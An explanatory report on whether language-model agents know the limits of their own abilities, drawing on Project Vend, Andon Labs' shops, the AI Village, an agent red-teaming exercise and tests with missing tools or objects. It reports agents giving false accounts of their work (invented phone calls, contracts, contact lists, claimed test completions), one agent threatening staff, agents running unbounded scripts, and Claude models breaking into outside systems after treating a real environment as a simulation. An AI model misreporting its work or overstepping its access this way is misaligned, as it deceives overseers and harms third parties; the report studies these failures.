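# Do AI agents know what they cannot do? How language model agents judge their own abilities

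## What an agent would need to know about itself

On April 1, 2025, an AI system running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office told customers it would deliver their products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, according to *Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of the trial. The system was a language model, a program that generates text, and could not make the deliveries because it had no body.

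The shopkeeper was what engineers call an agent, a language model that plans and acts over many steps through tools such as email, a web browser or a code shell. Its model was Claude Sonnet 3.7. In a short set of instructions, the developers told the model that it owned a vending machine, had a starting balance and had to make a profit. Its tools let it search the web, send messages and change the prices at the checkout. Its memory was a set of notes, because the full history of the shop would not have fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Changing any of these parts, not only the model, may change what the agent can do.

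A chatbot that overrates its abilities usually just gives a bad answer, but an agent can do more damage because it makes commitments, meaning promises, acceptances and actions that others will rely on or that are hard to undo. To commit sensibly, it needs a self-model of capability, which is whatever inside the agent lets it predict what it can and cannot do. Anything that serves this function qualifies, even a table of past success rates, so having a self-model does not imply consciousness.

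### Ability belongs to agent and environment together

The psychologist James Gibson coined the noun "affordance" in *The Theory of Affordances*, a 1979 book chapter, for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but knee height depends on the person, so the same bench can be a seat for an adult and an obstacle for a child. An affordance, Gibson wrote, "points both ways, to the environment and to the observer." Tools also change what an environment affords, as when a chimpanzee behind bars uses a stick to get a banana it could not otherwise reach.

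People judge some of their own affordances well. *Perception of Affordance during Short-Term Exposure to Weightlessness in Parabolic Flight* recounts an experiment by William Warren in which participants looked at stairs of different heights and picked out the ones they could climb normally. Their choices agreed with a biomechanical model of what their bodies could do. This ability depends on strength and flexibility as well as leg length. *Affordance Boundaries Are Defined by Dynamic Capabilities of Parkour Athletes* notes that the highest climbable stair, relative to leg length, is lower for elderly people and higher for women with very flexible joints.

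*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as an affordance in a given situation when its actual outcome is close enough to the one the agent intends. For example, a robot hand's pick-up routine is an affordance when the hand is beside a block, but not when it is across the room and would grab only air. The team also tested a planner on a block-stacking task, giving it a perfect simulation of the physics and varying only the accuracy of its information about which actions were available. Wrong information ruined the plans despite the perfect simulation, especially when the planner had little time to search.

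What a software agent can do depends on its tools. Claude Sonnet 3.7 can email a supplier only if it has a working email tool. In the shop trial that Andon Labs ran with Anthropic, it had a limited tool that could reach Andon Labs staff, who played the wholesaler, but could not send real email.

### Limits of form, setup and skill

A limit of form is something the agent cannot do because of what it is. The shopkeeper, for example, could not deliver a parcel in person. But "I will have it delivered" could have been true, because the shop's instructions said that people at Andon Labs would do physical work for an hourly fee.

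A limit of setup is something an agent cannot do because its deployment lacks a tool, permission or object that the task requires. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a February 2026 exercise in which twenty researchers probed agents that had email accounts and shell access. One researcher asked an agent to delete an email, but nobody had set up a tool for deleting emails. Another agent on the same model could have deleted it if it had such a tool.

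An agent reaches a limit of skill when it can attempt a task but will probably fail. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2-Codex to make 100 demanding software repairs. The agent had the code and the tools to edit it, but it succeeded on 35% of the repairs, and its forecasts of success were much higher.

This classification is the report's own, and the studies cited do not use it. It is useful because the three kinds of limit affect an agent's chance of success differently. If the limit is the agent's form, the right probability of success is zero in every deployment of that agent. If the limit is its setup, the probability is also zero until someone adds the missing tool, and the agent can often discover this by checking which tools it has. If the limit is skill, the probability is somewhere in between, and the agent cannot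 learn it from the tool list. An agent that correctly denies having a body may still badly overrate its chances with a repair, so good results on one kind of limit are weak evidence about the others. The boundaries between the kinds can also move, since a language model that controls a robot can carry a parcel.

### Where the knowledge could come from

Every language model starts with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge number of documents, most of them written by people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model learns in this way to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant inherits human habits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and OpenAI's o3 sometimes described running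 code on its own MacBook Pro. The account fits the blazer example, although its proponents are unsure how complete it is. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that the training text also contains no data on the model's own behaviour, because that behaviour does not exist yet. At best, the text describes earlier models, which may have had different abilities.

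In post-training, the next stage, developers adjust the model so that its responses better match what they want, and they can teach it that it is an AI without a body. But this training normally ends before deployment, so it cannot cover a tool that a customer adds or removes a month later. Training a model to describe its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) trained models further on records of their own behaviour. The models could get better at predicting that behaviour, but it also shifted, so the tuned model was partly describing how it used to behave. Post-training may also make a model too ready to say yes. Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made the shopkeeper far too willing to grant requests immediately.

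Blandfort and Pawar asked models from six labs to predict their own results on nine evaluations. On the one that measured capability subject by subject, a model's description of itself correlated with its actual results at only +0.06, where 1 would be a perfect match. Showing the model the exact test questions raised the correlation to +0.43. The average of what other models said about themselves matched the model's results better, at +0.62, and the other models' measured scores matched them better still, at +0.83. This suggests that the two kinds of training leave models with a decent theory of what AI assistants find hard but little private knowledge of themselves. There was little such knowledge to have, since only about 4% of the reliable variation in capability was specific to the individual model. A general theory can therefore help a model considerably in judging its limits of skill,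 at least in judging which subjects are hard. It doesn't help with limits of setup, which can differ between two copies of the same model.

The instructions and the tool list are then the obvious place for an agent to learn about its present deployment. In OpenClaw, the open-source framework that Shapira and colleagues used, files describing the agent's persona, operating rules and tool conventions enter the model's context at every turn. Whoever writes these files can get things wrong. According to its instructions, the shopkeeper was communicating by email, but it was actually using Slack, a workplace chat service. OpenClaw agents can also rewrite their own files, so a mistaken belief can become a standing instruction. Correct instructions do not guarantee correct behaviour either. The shopkeeper's instructions included the words "You are a digital agent", but it still promised to make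 a delivery in person.

Finally, an agent can attempt a task and see what happens. The result is the most direct evidence of its skill in that setting, but it arrives after the attempt, when the agent may already have promised to do the task. The agent also has to read the result correctly, and Shapira and colleagues saw agents report a task as complete while the state of the system contradicted them. It then has to keep applying what it learned. The shopkeeper agent announced that it would abolish discount codes and was offering them again within days. An accurate record of an agent's behaviour can also be less useful to that agent than to another model. Across their evaluations, Blandfort and Pawar found that models shown their own measured history scored +0.19 at predicting the rest of their behaviour, while a separate model reading the same history scored +0.28.

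### Putting a number on it

Researchers test a self-model by asking for a probability and comparing it with what happens. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(IK), the "probability that I know", which later work still builds on. The researchers had a model answer each trivia question 30 times and used the share of correct answers as the measure of whether it knew the answer. They then trained an extra output on the model to predict that share from the question alone. The prediction was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013. It rose to 78% when they put an encyclopedia article on the Idaho hall of fame before the question, although they had not trained the predictor on such articles. The prediction changed appropriately, because whether the model knew the answer depended on the text it was given.

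Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) measured a model's own knowledge or only how hard a question was. They compared two models of equal size but different training data, using questions that only one of them got right. Each model gave the questions it alone got right a probability about six points higher than the questions only the other got right. P(IK) therefore reflected some self-knowledge, but also a good deal of general question difficulty.

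Kaddour and colleagues extended the idea to agents as P(IS), the "probability that I succeed". This is the probability that an agent built on a particular model succeeds at a task, given the information available when someone asks for the estimate. Recalling a capital city takes one step, but fixing a bug takes a series of file edits, commands and test runs, any of which can go wrong. The right estimate may also change once the agent has read the code.

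Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks and solve the same four. Agent A estimates its probability of success at 0.8 for every task. Agent B estimates 0.9 for the four it will solve and 0.7 for the six it will fail.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual success rates. Of the tasks an agent gives a 0.8 chance of success, eight in ten should succeed, but for Agent A only four in ten do. Overconfidence is the mean stated probability minus the actual success rate, which for A is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.40. Agent B's mean is 0.78 and its overconfidence is 0.38, so the two agents are nearly identical on this measure.

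AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their level. It is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task got a higher probability than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. All of A's pairs of solved and failed tasks are ties, so A scores 0.5, the same as guessing. B scores 1.0 because all 24 of its pairs are in the right order. For real models, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) classify an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.7 as low to marginal ability in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*.

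Expected calibration error is the gap between the average forecast and the success rate within each group of similar forecasts, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. A's forecasts form a single group, with an error of 0.40. B is off by 0.1 on four tasks and by 0.7 on six, so its error is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.46, slightly worse than A's. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. It reflects both calibration and order, and lower is better. A scores 0.40 and B about 0.30, both worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by always saying 0.5.

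A model's predictions of its own success can rank unfamiliar tasks well even when the predicted probabilities are inaccurate. Kadavath and colleagues' largest predictor, trained only on trivia, separated the arithmetic problems the model could solve from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.93, but its Brier score, which measures the error in its probabilities, was 0.19. Training that included arithmetic cut the Brier score to 0.04.

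Simple agreement, meaning how often a model's self-reports match its results, is a poor substitute for any of these measures. Park and colleagues explain that a model that answers 90% of questions correctly can say "yes, I know this" to every one and be right about itself 90% of the time, even if it can't tell which answers are wrong. Gemini 3 Flash came close to this, saying yes to 96% of questions. Its self-reports matched its results 91% of the time, the best of three commercial models. But it scored worst of the three on a measure that corrects for the tendency to say yes, with 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 2.5 is nearly perfect.

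### When to commit

Suppose an agent gains G if it keeps a commitment, loses L if it breaks one, and gets nothing if it declines. If its probability of success is p, committing is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(G + L).

With G = 1 and L = 3, the threshold is 0.75. Agent A forecasts 0.8 for every task, which is above the threshold, so it takes on all ten, gains 4, loses 18 and ends at −14. Agent B accepts the four tasks it rated 0.9, turns down the six it rated 0.7 and ends at +4, although the two agents are almost equally overconfident.

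The table adds an Agent C, which is Agent A after someone has corrected its average. It states 0.4 every time.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Result with G = 1, L = 3 | −14 | +4 | 0 |

C is perfectly calibrated and has the best Brier score, but it never accepts a task. Correcting its average estimate stopped the losses but didn't help it identify which four tasks to accept. B was lucky that the threshold suited its estimates. If the penalty for a broken promise were 1, the threshold would drop to 0.5, and B would accept everything and finish at −2. If the penalty were 10, the threshold would rise to about 0.91, and B would refuse even the tasks it was going to solve. An agent needs estimates that rank tasks correctly,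 so that it can choose among them, and that are at the right level, so that it knows where to stop accepting them.

In practice, refusing usually carries some loss. If that loss is c, the threshold falls to (L − c)/(G + L), so with c = 1 the agent in the example should commit whenever its probability of success is above 0.5. With a limit of form, that probability is zero, so an agent that can't turn up in person shouldn't promise to unless the loss from refusing would be at least as large as the loss from breaking the promise.

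*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) builds this kind of judgment into its definition of autonomy, which has six levels. At L0, a factory arm repeats its motions even when the part is missing. At L1, a grammar checker suggests corrections, and at L2, a robot vacuum cleans by itself but needs a person to get past new obstacles. An L3 agent has full autonomy in some conditions and decides for itself when to hand control back. An L4 agent has full autonomy but a human can override it, as with a supervised warehouse robot, and an L5 agent has no human oversight.

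Mirsky's example of L3 is a surgical robot that sutures a wound and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. A designer could specify such triggers in advance, so the robot would not need to estimate its own skill. Shapira and colleagues, who include Mirsky, interpret L3 more strictly: the agent must recognise when a situation exceeds its competence. They place their own agents at L2 because the agents lack the self-model needed to do this. Those agents often asked humans for detailed instructions, even when told to act alone. Shapira and colleagues do not count getting stuck and waiting as L3, because they require an L3 agent to monitor its own boundaries and start the handover itself.

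## Reports from agents at work

According to Anthropic, the trouble in Project Vend began on the afternoon of March 31, 2025, the day before the agent running the shop promised to turn up in a blazer. The agent described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but nobody of that name worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". That night it also claimed to have gone to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs.

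The agent made its promise of deliveries the next morning, and Anthropic employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. The agent responded by trying to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that the date was April 1. Its notes described a meeting with security that never happened, where it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. It gave employees this explanation, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop. The employees' correction had not ended the episode, but the agent's own false report of a meeting seems to have done so. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or how the agent recovered.

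An agent can withdraw a promise, such as the one to make the delivery, before anyone acts on it. A false report of a past action, such as the contract signing, does a different kind of damage. Shapira and colleagues point out that it leaves a false record that people and other agents may use in later decisions.

### Claims that need a body or a signature

Other agents from the same period also acted as if they had bodies. The AI Village project gives each agent a computer, internet access and a place in a group chat, and assigns the group goals such as raising money for charity. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that early in 2025 agents occasionally mistook themselves for humans and planned events and experiments that they would attend in person.

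In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and put an agent called Luna in charge. Luna had to make the shop profitable but could otherwise run it as it liked. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, which draws on NBC News reporting, Luna claimed to have signed the lease, but Andon Labs had signed it. The signing legally required a human notary. This is best treated as a limit of form, because Luna is software and no extra tool would have helped, although a change in the law might.

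Luna did sometimes describe its own nature correctly. It interviewed job applicants by video call with its camera off, and when one asked why, it replied, "I'm an AI. I have no face." An agent may state a limit correctly when asked about it directly, as Luna was here, and still ignore that limit when describing what it has done.

### Missing tools and missing objects

In a phone interview with NBC News, Luna explained why a particular brand of tea suited the shop, although the shop sold no tea. Within minutes of the call, Luna emailed a correction, which Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’* quotes: "We do not sell tea. I don't know why I said that." Luna attributed the error to a tendency to fabricate plausible details under conversational pressure. NBC found that Luna used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for text and Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, which is faster and cheaper but more prone to confusion, for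 speech. Claude was therefore probably apologizing for a claim that Gemini had made.

A few weeks later, in Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, the reporter asked Luna for an example of a mistake. Luna answered that its voice agent, Wren, had promised to call customers back, although the phone line could only receive calls. The reporter said they had been waiting for one of those calls. Luna apologised, said it should have sent an email or arranged a time for the reporter to ring again, and blamed its own briefing of Wren. If Luna's explanation is right, the information that the line could not make calls existed somewhere in the agent but did not reach the part that answered the phone.

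The explanation is Luna's own, though, and other parts of the interview give reason for caution. Luna told the reporter over the phone that it was Claude, which was false if Gemini still handled speech. It also listed tea among the shop's products again. The shop may have started selling tea by then, but if not, Luna was repeating a mistake it had already apologized for by email.

Andon Labs put another agent, Mona, in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Even after learning that the kitchen had no stove, Mona did not find out what the remaining equipment could do before making another suggestion.

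OpenAI's o3 claimed to have done things that its setup gave it no tools to do. In April 2025, the research group Transluce tested a pre-release version in over 1,000 conversations, and in 71 transcripts the model claimed to have run code on a laptop outside the chat. After the release, Zvi mocked the model in *o3 Is a Lying Liar* for claiming to have made several phone calls within eight seconds to ask how the coffee company Blue Bottle produced its oatmeal.

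In a team of agents, a false claim of this kind can waste everyone's time. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how o3 insisted that it had a phone and that the other agents could rely on it to call venues for an event. It also told them about a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. The other agents went along with this, and each agent spent more than eight hours on the list, or about four days of the project, which then ran for two hours a day. Tekofsky suggests that o3 tended to fill gaps with plausible placeholder data and that, after the system condensed its memory, o3 had no record that the data were fake. Other agents could sometimes detect o3's false claims by checking the evidence. When o3 announced that it had won a vote on its leadership, Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted the votes and found that nine of the 13 were against o3.

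Ash, the agent in Shapira and colleagues' exercise that had no tool for deleting email, looked for another way to do the job. After asking for confirmation, it reset its local email program and reported that the secret in the email was gone. But it had removed only its own access to its mail, and its owner could still see the message in the mailbox on the provider's website.

### Results that agents overrated

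Some false reports concerned tasks the agents were equipped to attempt. In the AI Village, Claude Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at Mahjong when it had not matched a single piece, and Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed over 50 benchmark tests after doing a fraction of them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 said it had successfully programmed a controller for wheeled robots, but it had no robot and had run no tests, so nobody could tell whether the controller worked. It also reported sending outreach emails and setting up web pages for its online shop, until a fan wrote to say that none of this had happened.

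Cases in which agents falsely report success are only weak evidence about how well they forecast it. An agent could judge its chances well beforehand and still misreport the result, or judge them badly and report the result accurately.

False reports also became more exaggerated as agents repeated them. Several Claude agents in the Village were promoting a web tool that checked people's eligibility for benefits, and the charity Heifer International turned it down in two replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. Opus 4.1 read the rejection it received correctly, but over tens of emails it gradually escalated to claiming that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. The agent's memory, which the system included in every prompt, contained both the rejection and the supposed endorsement.

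Agents also make promises about their own conduct, and keeping them takes a different skill from doing a task once. Ash announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but replied again whenever somebody new addressed it. Mira, another agent in the exercise, promised to stop carrying out one researcher's file requests, but Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the new rule in its memory files. Writing a rule down is not always enough. In August 2026, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of its own policy (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

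The table sorts the main cases by the limit the agent ran into and by whether it made a promise or a false report.

| Limit | Promise about the future | False report about the past or present |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Delivering in a blazer; attending events in person | Signing a contract in person; signing a lease |
| Setup | Calling a reporter back; calling venues | Running code on a laptop; making phone calls; having a list of 93 contacts; deleting an email without the tool for it |
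| Skill | No longer responding | Winning at Mahjong; completing over 50 benchmark tests |

There are more false reports than promises here, but that may be because false reports are easier to catch. Anyone with access to the mailbox can check whether an email is gone, while a promise to call back seems fine until the call doesn't come.

Shapira and colleagues judge that their agents lack the self-model needed for Mirsky's L3, yet take actions suited to L4, such as installing software and changing their own configuration. One of their observations complicates the judgement about the self-model. When a researcher asked Ash to keep updating and checking a file, Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and declared the setup complete. Asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop, but it left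 the two scripts running and offered to build a bigger version.

Ash could therefore produce some of the relevant knowledge when asked, but it did not act on it. The case studies do not compare agents' forecasts with their results, so they can't show whether an agent lacks a self-model or has one and fails to use it. The difference doesn't change the result for the person whose server is running the scripts, but it matters to a developer, because an agent that already has the knowledge may only need a prompt to consult it.

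### Abilities and reach that agents underestimated

Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks in the AI Village unable to list a product for sale because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It blamed faulty software, became convinced that it was trapped and published a plea for help. The agent mistook its own lack of skill for a software fault, and so looked for a repair when it needed to try again or use another method. Its notes probably made things worse. Tekofsky explains that the agent had recorded repeated interface errors, so it expected the next misclick to be a bug too. Its complaints also led other agents to doubt their own computers.

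Gemini also gave up on things it was good at. It was doing very well at an idle game, in which points build up with little input, but it quit because the screen would not scroll, even though there was nothing more to scroll to.

The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could act without waiting for a human message, through a check-in every 30 minutes and jobs scheduled for a set time. The agents rarely used either on their own initiative, which surprised the researchers. This is not clear evidence that the agents underrated themselves, because scheduled jobs often failed until a software upgrade on February 10, 2026, and an agent may leave a tool unused for reasons other than believing it can't use it.

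Luna told Sherwood News that it had been too cautious about pricing and stock in its early days, until a board member told it to do the analysis and decide. But an agent is sometimes right to refer a problem upwards. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, lists broken tools and missing capabilities among the problems Luna takes to the board. An agent that did this reliably would meet much of what Mirsky's L3 requires. However, the post is Luna's description of its own habits, and the case of the caller who never heard back suggests that Luna does not always follow them.

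Agents also underestimate how much of what they say and do reaches other people. Ash said it would "reply silently via email only" but posted the reply in a public channel on the chat service Discord. At the end of the Sherwood interview, while still on the call, Luna said what sounded like a private note about how well it had gone.

Tekofsky found that by late 2025, agents in the Village more often assumed they were in training or an evaluation. For example, Gemini 3 Pro referred in its reasoning to the date "in this simulation", although the agents had real internet access and were writing to real people.

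The same kind of error had serious consequences in tests of hacking ability that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the Claude models to the open internet. In four incidents, the models got into the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It has signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation.

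The shopkeeper in Project Vend contradicted its accurate instructions about being a digital agent, so a rule of always deferring to instructions would have helped it. That rule would not have helped the models in the hacking tests, which relied on inaccurate instructions despite evidence to the contrary. Those models needed to compare their instructions with what their tools returned.

### How often it happens, and in which models

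None of the available counts measures how often agents fail in ordinary use. Transluce's 71 transcripts are at most about 7% of its conversations, but those conversations were tests of a single pre-release model. Tekofsky's team reviewed 109,000 summaries of the Village agents' reasoning and found 64 cases (about 0.06%) in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate information and then did so. This count excludes false claims made with no stated intention to fabricate, which Tekofsky describes as more common.

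The search for further hacking incidents has a similar problem. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic first had an AI agent scan 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and the scan missed one of the four incidents. A broader search of 481 million transcripts found no others, but it could also have missed cases. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts means little as a rate without knowing how many of those runs gave a model the chance to reach a real system. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate rates because they considered one concrete example enough to prove that a vulnerability exists.

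Causes are equally hard to isolate. Each model in the Village ran as a single copy with a single memory, so a habit might come from the model or from something that copy wrote down months earlier. In Shapira and colleagues' exercise, Ash ran on Kimi K2.5 and Mira on Claude Opus 4.6, but they also had different owners and handled different requests, so comparing them would not show which model judges its limits more accurately.

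Some reports suggest that newer models do better. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of inventing resources such as a phone or a budget, and that Gemini 3 Pro persisted through setbacks where Gemini 2.5 Pro had often given up. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told NBC News that earlier vending machine agents kept buying without understanding how close they were to bankruptcy, and that Luna understood its finances better. But the Village's goals, working hours and number of agents all changed during 2025, and GPT-5.2 came out only in December, so it had little time to repeat o3's mistakes.

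Agents still gave false accounts of their actions in November 2026, when an investor's shopping agent bought 72 eggs that were not on the shopping list. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes the exchange that followed. The agent first said it could find no note explaining the choice, then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of the list. When the investor replied that the list had no such line, the agent conceded that it had added the eggs without any reason. Buying groceries was well within the agent's abilities, but it could not say why it had bought these.

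## Experiments with missing tools and impossible tasks

Case reports often leave it unclear what the right answer was. When Luna told a reporter for the second time that Andon Market sold tea, the claim might have been true by then. Experimenters avoid this problem by creating the limit themselves. They remove a tool, file or object that a task needs, or set a task that nobody can complete. They then record whether the agent reports the problem, tries a substitute or pretends to have succeeded. Because they know what is missing, they know what the agent should have said. They can repeat the test hundreds of times on several models to measure the failure rate under known conditions.

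### One question and its possible answers

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind built around 296 software tools. One example question is "What is the current time in Park Forest Village?" A language model has no clock, so it needs a tool to answer. In one condition, the model gets no tools and is told only that it is a helpful assistant. In another, it gets a single irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Two people reviewed every question, and the team removed any that a model could partly answer from memory. The right response in both conditions is therefore to admit that the necessary tool is missing.

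A second language model grades the responses. In a typical failure, the model being tested writes a call to an invented tool, get_current_time, and then writes the tool's reply, so the user receives a precise but made-up time. Using the irrelevant tool also counts as a failure.

The table shows how four responses to the clock question would score. Its last column is a feasible control, the same question with a working clock tool. Yin and colleagues' test has only the first two conditions.

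| Response | No tools | Calculator only | Working clock tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it has no way to check the time | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Invents a tool and reports a time | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Uses the calculator and reports a time | Not possible | Fail | Not possible |
| Calls the clock tool and reports its reply | Not possible | Not possible | Pass |

Without the last column, a program that answered "I can't do that" to everything would get a perfect score. On a test with equal numbers of possible and impossible questions, that program would get half of them right, and so would an agent that always assumes it has the tool. Neither can tell possible questions from impossible ones, so both have an AUROC of 0.5.

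### Household tasks with absent objects

The same design works for robots. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave language models a household task and a written list of the objects in the scene. The models had to turn the task into formal goals, such as "the book is on the shelf", that a robot's planning software could use. The study examined only these goals and did not have a robot carry them out. The paper appeared in the Findings of EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing.

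The team altered prompts from an existing benchmark to create 2,574 mismatches between task and scene in two simulated environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. It tested 12 models, from small open ones such as Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the share of absent objects that models included in their goals in VirtualHome, from the best model to the worst.

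| Mismatch | Example | Right response | Absent objects used |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task mentions an extra object | "Be sure not to bump into the printer", with no printer in the scene | Plan the original task | 0–81% |
| The scene uses another name | The task says "bucket" and the scene says "pail" | Plan with the scene's name | 7–37% |
| One needed object is missing | Books to pack into a carton, but no books | Make no plan | 8–55% |
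| All needed objects are missing | Soap to put in a washing machine, but only a table and a plate | Make no plan | 20–71% |

Some of these failures matter less than others. One model set the goal of not touching the absent printer, which counted as an invented object even though the goal was harmless. Writing "bucket" for "pail" could confuse the planning software, but the model had matched the two objects correctly. The cases with missing objects are better evidence about whether a model notices that it can't do a task. In those cases, every model sometimes used objects that were not in the scene. Another measure was the share of all the objects a model mentioned that were absent. For GPT-4o, this share rose from 1% on the original prompts to 37% when everything the model needed was missing.

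The rates were lower in BEHAVIOR. With all the needed objects missing, no model used more than 26% of them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash used none. BEHAVIOR's tasks specify simple movements, such as putting a modem under a table. A VirtualHome task may be only to write an email, so the model has to work out that it needs a computer and a keyboard. Chakraborty and colleagues think that filling in these gaps leads models to invent more objects.

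The models were given the list of objects, and some noticed what was missing. One small model, trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, wrote that the washing machine was not on the list but that "it's implied because the task involves loading clothes into it". That would be a reasonable guess if the list were incomplete. Some of the invented objects may therefore come from models giving the instruction more weight than the list, which could lead a real robot to try to operate a machine that isn't there.

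Even when models did not invent objects, they often did not refuse the task. Chakraborty and colleagues checked five of the larger models and measured what share of their outputs without invented objects were refusals or empty plans. When all the needed objects were missing, the share ranged from 17% for Mistral Large to 74% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When only one was missing, it was between 3% and 20%. These lower figures partly reflect strict scoring, since some tasks may still be worth doing in part without one object.

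Otherwise, the models did something else. In a bathroom without a washing machine, one switched on the shower. Another, told to pick up a cat, wrote that there was no cat and the goal could not be fulfilled, then set itself the goal of picking up some clothes. This model stated the limit and then ignored it, as Luna did when it said it had no face but claimed to have signed a lease.

The team tried two kinds of feedback on three of the smaller models. A general message that the response was inconsistent with the scene helped a little, reducing Llama 3 8B's use of absent objects from 66% to 59% when all the needed objects were missing. A message naming the missing objects cut it to 25%, but Qwen 14B still used 42% of the absent objects after being told they were absent. The same kind of message almost eliminated the use of extra objects such as the printer, bringing it to about 5% or less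 in all three models. A model can still plan the task after dropping the printer, but it has to give up the task if the washing machine is missing. Naming the missing objects also requires a program that compares the plan with the scene, and such a program could simply block the plan.

### Whether stronger reasoning makes it worse

Yin and colleagues tested whether training a model to reason makes it invent more tools. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that failed on 35% of the questions when it had no tools and on 55% when it had an irrelevant one. They then trained it to write out its reasoning before calling tools, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. The model became better at using tools, but its failure rate rose to 90% with no tools and 100% with an irrelevant one.

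The rate of invented tools also rose when the team trained the same starting model on school mathematics problems that involved no tools, which suggests that the model had not simply learned to call tools at every opportunity. General damage to the model's ability to follow instructions explains little or none of the increase, since the tool-trained model's score on a standard test of that ability fell only from 62.4 to 59.8.

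They also trained a copy on the same tool-use tasks without the written reasoning. Its failure rate with no tools available rose only to 41%, so Yin and colleagues concluded that the reasoning step was the factor most closely associated with the increase. But the reasoning copy also learned the training tasks better. Its average reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other copy's reached only 0.28. The reasoning copy may have invented more tools partly because it had developed a stronger habit of calling them. Comparing the copies at equal reward would help separate these explanations.

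Switching reasoning on in a finished model has a smaller effect. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without a "thinking" stage. With no tools, its failure rate was 4.1% without thinking and 5.4% with it, a difference of about four questions out of 296 that could easily be chance. With an irrelevant tool, thinking raised the rate from 36% to 57%, an increase of about 60 questions. The prompt may explain some of the failures with irrelevant tools, because the version for reasoning models included an instruction to think and then call a function. Some questions in the no-tool condition also asked for a missing tool by name, so a model might have treated the request as evidence that the tool existed.

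In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning did harm when objects needed for the task were missing. With all the needed objects missing in VirtualHome, the model still used 62% of them with reasoning on, compared with 47% with it off. With one missing, the figures were 51% and 39%. When the task was possible, reasoning reduced the model's use of extra objects from 5% to 0.2% and its use of the wrong name from 20% to 8%. Reasoning seems to have helped the model find a way to complete the task, but made it more likely to make up the missing parts when there was no way.

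OpenAI's o3, which claimed to have run code on a laptop, showed a related pattern on questions about people. According to its April 2025 system card, it answered 59% correctly, compared with 47% for its predecessor o1, but it also made up answers more often (33% against 16%). OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, so it made more true claims and more false ones. The test measured factual recall, so it offers only indirect support for a link between reasoning and invented tools.

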